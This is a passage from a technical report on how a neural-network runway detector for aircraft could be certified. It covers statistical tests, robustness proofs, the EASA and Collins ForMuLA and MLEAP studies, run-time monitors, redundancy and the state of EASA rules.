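| Dusk | 900 | 25 | 4.2% |
| Night | 100 | 30 | 41% |

The overall limit of 1.2% would badly mislead an airline that flies only at night. This approach still assumes that the night images in the test are typical of those the aircraft will encounter.

Robustness proofs cover a different kind of change, in which each image is altered slightly. Suppose a new camera changes each entry of every image by at most 2/255, and a verifier has proved the network correct and locally robust to changes of that size on 7,000 of 10,000 test images. Then the error with the new camera is at most 30.8%, whatever the pattern of changes. This limit is high because every unproved image counts as an error.

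Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen recent flights and finds none in conditions that the test left out, we can be 95% confident that such flights make up at most 1% of the total. This figure applies to the period and routes the flights came from, and a new route or a repainted runway can make it out of date.

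## Assembling the evidence for an aircraft vision function

Each method described so far supports only part of the case that a runway detector is safe to fly. How much evidence a manufacturer needs depends on what a failure could do. Aviation authorities sort software into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A detector that draws a box on a display for a pilot who can already see the runway might belong to level D, where a failure has minor effects. A detector that guides the aircraft to the ground without a pilot's supervision would belong to level A.

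### A precedent without a camera

The closest worked example is a network that takes sensor readings instead of images. In the ForMuLA project, which published its report in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. They assessed the data with statistical methods and used formal tools to check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

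One intended behaviour is monotonicity. When a signal that indicates wear rises, the estimated life should not get longer. Around a test point $x_0$ with positive readings, one can write this as

$$x_{0,i}\le x_i\le(1+s)\,x_{0,i}\ \text{ for every wear signal } i\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\le f(x_0),$$

with all other readings fixed. This version compares each worse reading only with $x_0$. The estimate could fall from 100 hours to 60 after a 10% rise and climb back to 80 after a 20% rise without violating it.

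*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) replaces a requirement on all possible readings with local properties at the test points. It then combines bound propagation with a search for counterexamples by simulation. It leaves open how well the test points represent the readings between them, so even a proof at every test point would not establish the original requirement.

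EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can serve several of EASA's certification objectives, but they recommended no particular tool.

*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) turned the bearing problem into a public test for verifiers. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the test has three networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The robustness specifications let 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40%, and the monotonicity specifications shift readings by 5 to 20%. In the 2026 contest, seven verifiers solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17. CORA proved the same 45 but found no counterexamples for the other 17.

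The 17 refutations do not show that the network is unfit for use, because a 40% change in 16 readings may be far beyond real sensor noise. An applicant would still have to explain every counterexample that a real sensor could produce.

### Why a camera network is harder

At most 16 readings vary in one of the robustness specifications, whereas all 921,600 values of the runway camera can vary. If every input affected a linear bound equally, the variable part of the bound would be 57,600 times as wide for the camera. Input splitting is practical with 16 readings, but not with a whole image.

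The bearing network returns a single number, subject to linear conditions, whereas a detector's specification has to account for overlapping boxes and how duplicates are removed.

The most important difference is that engineers can state what the bearing network should do in terms of its inputs, because each input is a measurement with a known meaning. No similar rule connects the brightness of one pixel with the position of the runway. Mistakes are also easier to correct in maintenance, where a mechanic can inspect the bearing, than during a landing, when there may be only seconds to act.

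### What the MLEAP project concluded

EASA passed the ForMuLA results on to the MLEAP study. *MLEAP*, the study's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes three test cases, none of which deals with landing. One network transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and the third helps drones avoid collisions.

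They rate formal methods as suitable for checking the stability of both the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. For corner cases, they suggest combining formal and statistical methods. They consider only formal methods suitable for checking whether the whole system can ever enter an unsafe state (reachability). These ratings are judgements made in advance, not measured scores.

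*Formal Validation of Stability, Generalisation and Robustness in Neural Network Perception* reports that most properties provable with current technology are local, except for networks with few inputs. Most of the tools are academic, although a few industrial ones are emerging. Generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no tool it tested could isolate any of them. Experts therefore still have to interpret the results.

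Galibert and colleagues also ask what 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed. Scattered misses would matter little to a runway detector because the next image would correct them, but errors can also cluster on one runway.

### Proofs about runway cameras

Published proofs for vision-based landing cover very small image changes, such as the slight brightness shifts and faint pixel noise that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested on approaches to Reykjavík. Durand and colleagues could certify Joby's runway classifier on only 1% of the images for a camera rotation of one degree, which an aircraft on approach easily exceeds.

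*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) addresses the landing itself. It uses the camera's geometry to build a network with fixed weights that calculates how the runway appears from each position, and joins this to the network that controls the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input instead of an image, much as in the taxiing study. A verifier can then check where the aircraft goes next. The result holds only for the images that the geometry predicts, so it does not cover dirt on the lens, cloud shadows or a truck on the runway.

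### From claims to evidence

The table outlines a possible case for a runway detector that works in daylight under a pilot's supervision. The numerical results are what each method would yield, at 95% confidence, if every trial succeeded.

| Claim | Method | Result | Assumptions | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data represent the operational domain | Count landings by runway, light, weather and distance, then have experts review the counts | A list of gaps to fill | The list of conditions is complete | Conditions nobody listed |
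| Training is stable | Retrain with 59 random seeds | At least 95% of seeds give an acceptable network | Same data and settings in every run | Wrong labels or tampering in the shared data |
| The detector works on new landings | One test on 300 unseen landings | At most 1% of landings contain a failure | Landings drawn at random from real operation | Rarer failures, new airports |
| Sensor noise does no harm | Branch and bound at 300 random anchors | Locally robust at 99% or more of the images | Noise stays within the stated limit; the verifier is sound | Larger changes; networks too big to verify |
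| A slightly tilted camera does no harm | Proofs over a range of angles at 300 random anchors | Robust to the stated tilt at 99% or more of the images | The scene is flat, or the camera only rotates | Tilts beyond the range, combined movements |
| Low sun is tolerable | Separate test on 300 landings with low sun | At most 1% of such landings contain a failure | The test landings are typical of low sun | Low sun combined with untested conditions |
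| The network on board matches the one analysed | Compare hidden values on the flight computer with the proved limits; test the verifier on known answers | No difference beyond rounding | Fixed number format and order of operations | Hardware faults, undiscovered bugs |
| The system notices dangerous errors | Test the monitor on 300 landings on which the detector fails | The monitor catches at least 99% of such failures | The test failures resemble real ones | Failures that also mislead the monitor |

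The proofs for sensor noise and tilt are the most doubtful entries. If the detector is a full-size YOLO network, no current verifier can supply them. Smoothing could replace the proof for noise, but the aircraft would then have to use the smoothed detector in flight, which runs the network many times per image.

Six rows contain a statistical result, each with 95% confidence, but all six together are only guaranteed to hold with 70% confidence. To raise that to 95%, the developer would need 477 trials without a failure for each of the five results with a 1% limit, instead of about 300. The retraining claim would also need more runs, and every further weather condition adds another test.

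The origin of the images matters too. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for runway detection that consists mostly of synthetic images, along with hand-labelled footage of real landings. The image generator calculates the corners of the runway from the camera's position, so labelling synthetic images takes little work. But 300 successes on synthetic landings support a claim only about the generator's images, so the developer needs real landings to support the claim about flight.

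### Monitors and backup systems

Since none of these results rules out a dangerous error in flight, designers add a run-time monitor, a simpler program that checks the network's output and can hand control to a backup. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace talk, describes this design for a drone-style collision-avoidance system. A neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route. A separate program predicts where both routes would take the aircraft relative to the intruder and selects one. The monitor checks only the proposed route, so it does not need to analyse the network's weights. Collins also tested the system with a deliberately defective network.

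A landing monitor can use simple geometry. If the camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide spans

$$\frac{500\times45}{1000}=22.5\ \text{pixels}$$

at a distance of 1,000 metres. If the detector reports 1,000 metres but draws a box 30 pixels wide, the box implies a distance of 750 metres, and the monitor raises an alarm. It can also compare successive images. At 70 metres per second and 30 images per second, the distance should shrink by about 2.3 metres per image, so a jump of 300 metres is an obvious error.

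These checks fail when the errors are consistent with each other. A taxiway half as wide as the runway spans 11.25 pixels at 1,000 metres, the same as the runway at 2,000 metres. If the detector mistakes the taxiway for the runway and reports 2,000 metres, the width matches the reported distance. A comparison with the position from satellite navigation would reveal the error.

Other monitors estimate how far to trust each output. An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an image differs too much from the training images, but the network may also be wrong about an image that resembles them. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents an enlarged set of landing images, cites work on conformal prediction for runway detection. In a simple version, the developer takes 999 labelled images and measures how far each predicted box must grow to contain the true runway. The developer then adds the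 950th smallest of these margins to every new box. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the labelled images, the enlarged box contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 95%. This probability is an average over all images, so the 5% of failures could all occur in haze.

A monitor that is too sensitive raises too many false alarms. A one-minute approach produces 1,800 images, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per image means almost two false alarms per landing. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most of them if they are independent, and would delay a genuine alarm by less than a tenth of a second.

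A developer needs to observe many detector errors to show that a monitor works. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99% of these errors. One landing in 100,000 then has an undetected error. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous errors, the developer would have to test it on about 300 of them and have it catch every one. Collecting that many would take about 300,000 ordinary landings. A defective network like Collins's produces errors much faster, but they may differ from the real network's errors.

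Redundancy has a similar weakness. If two systems each fail undetected on one landing in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one landing in ten billion. If 1% of the failures have a shared cause, both fail on about one in ten million, a thousand times as often. Two cameras running the same network rely on the same training data and face the same sun glare, so their failures are far from independent. A camera and a satellite receiver have fewer causes of failure in common.

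### Limiting where the detector may work

A narrower operational domain reduces what the developer has to show. Three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and 50 runways make 600 combinations, and 300 test landings for each would total 180,000. Allowing only clear daylight and ten runways leaves ten combinations and 3,000 landings.

The limit protects the aircraft only if an onboard monitor enforces it. The aircraft can use a clock and a navigation database to check whether it is day and whether the runway is on the list. Fresh paint on that runway, or a reflection from standing water, is much harder to detect. The aircraft also needs a safe response when it leaves the domain, such as handing over to another guidance system or abandoning the landing. Both take time, so the monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the pilot or autopilot to act.

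### The state of the rules

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and Issue 2 of the Concept Paper in March 2024. Both follow a W-shaped development process. Ordinary aviation software follows a V-shaped one, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds steps for managing the data, training the network and verifying it, followed by a second verification once the network runs on the aircraft's computer. A proof about the trained network belongs to the first verification, so the developer must show that it still holds after the network is converted to run on that computer.

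In November 2025, EASA moved from guidance towards rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, so it would suit the supervised detector better than an autonomous landing system. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to individual fields of aviation. The proposal is not binding, and until final rules apply, a manufacturer has to agree with the authority on what evidence it will accept.

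The industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was a draft at the end of 2025, so applicants should check which version is current. According to Cofer's outline of an earlier draft, developers must demonstrate generalisation, stability and robustness to show that the trained network has no unintended behaviour. The outline links robustness to inputs near the boundary of the operational domain, but EASA's definition also includes adversarial inputs, so a report that shows robustness in one sense may not satisfy the other.

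### Whether to require proof

Supporters of mandatory proof can point out that the usual measures of thorough testing do not work for neural networks. Testers of ordinary software check that their tests have run every part of the code and that each part serves a requirement. Cofer notes that tests can too easily reach full coverage of a neural network without revealing unintended behaviour, and that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Testing also cannot establish the failure rates that aviation demands. Large airliners must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and confirming that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure.

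Proof tools have also found real faults. Cofer reports that the verifier Marabou was used to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, had already used the verifier Venus on two other Boeing systems to establish when they operate safely or to find counterexamples.

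Those who consider testing and system design sufficient reply that the provable properties are rarely the ones that matter most. Proving that a detector tolerates faint pixel noise does not stop it from choosing the wrong runway, but checking its output against satellite navigation might. A general requirement for proof would also exclude almost every modern detector, including some that could help pilots. Engineers have long kept aircraft safe by adding backups for parts that sometimes fail.

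Cofer takes a position between the two. For functions with minor consequences, he would treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For the most critical functions, he would accept only networks with a small number of well-defined inputs, "not images", and a justification that they have no unintended behaviour. That justification could come from formal proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. The 2026 contest results give little reason to relax the exclusion of images, since no verifier handled a full-size detector. It remains unsettled how much evidence is enough for functions between these two levels. NASA (2024) collects the relevant kinds of evidence for machine-learnt components, but offers only preliminary suggestions for combining them into a case.

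Requiring a proof of the whole network seems excessive for a detector that only assists a pilot. Tests on real landings address more of the likely failures, and local proofs are useful extra evidence where the network is small enough. For an unsupervised landing, neither the tests nor the available proofs come close to showing that the detector meets the required failure rate, so most of the safety case would have to depend on the monitor and an independent backup. Both can be conventional programs with few inputs, so it is reasonable to require formal proof for them even though nobody can currently supply it for the detector.
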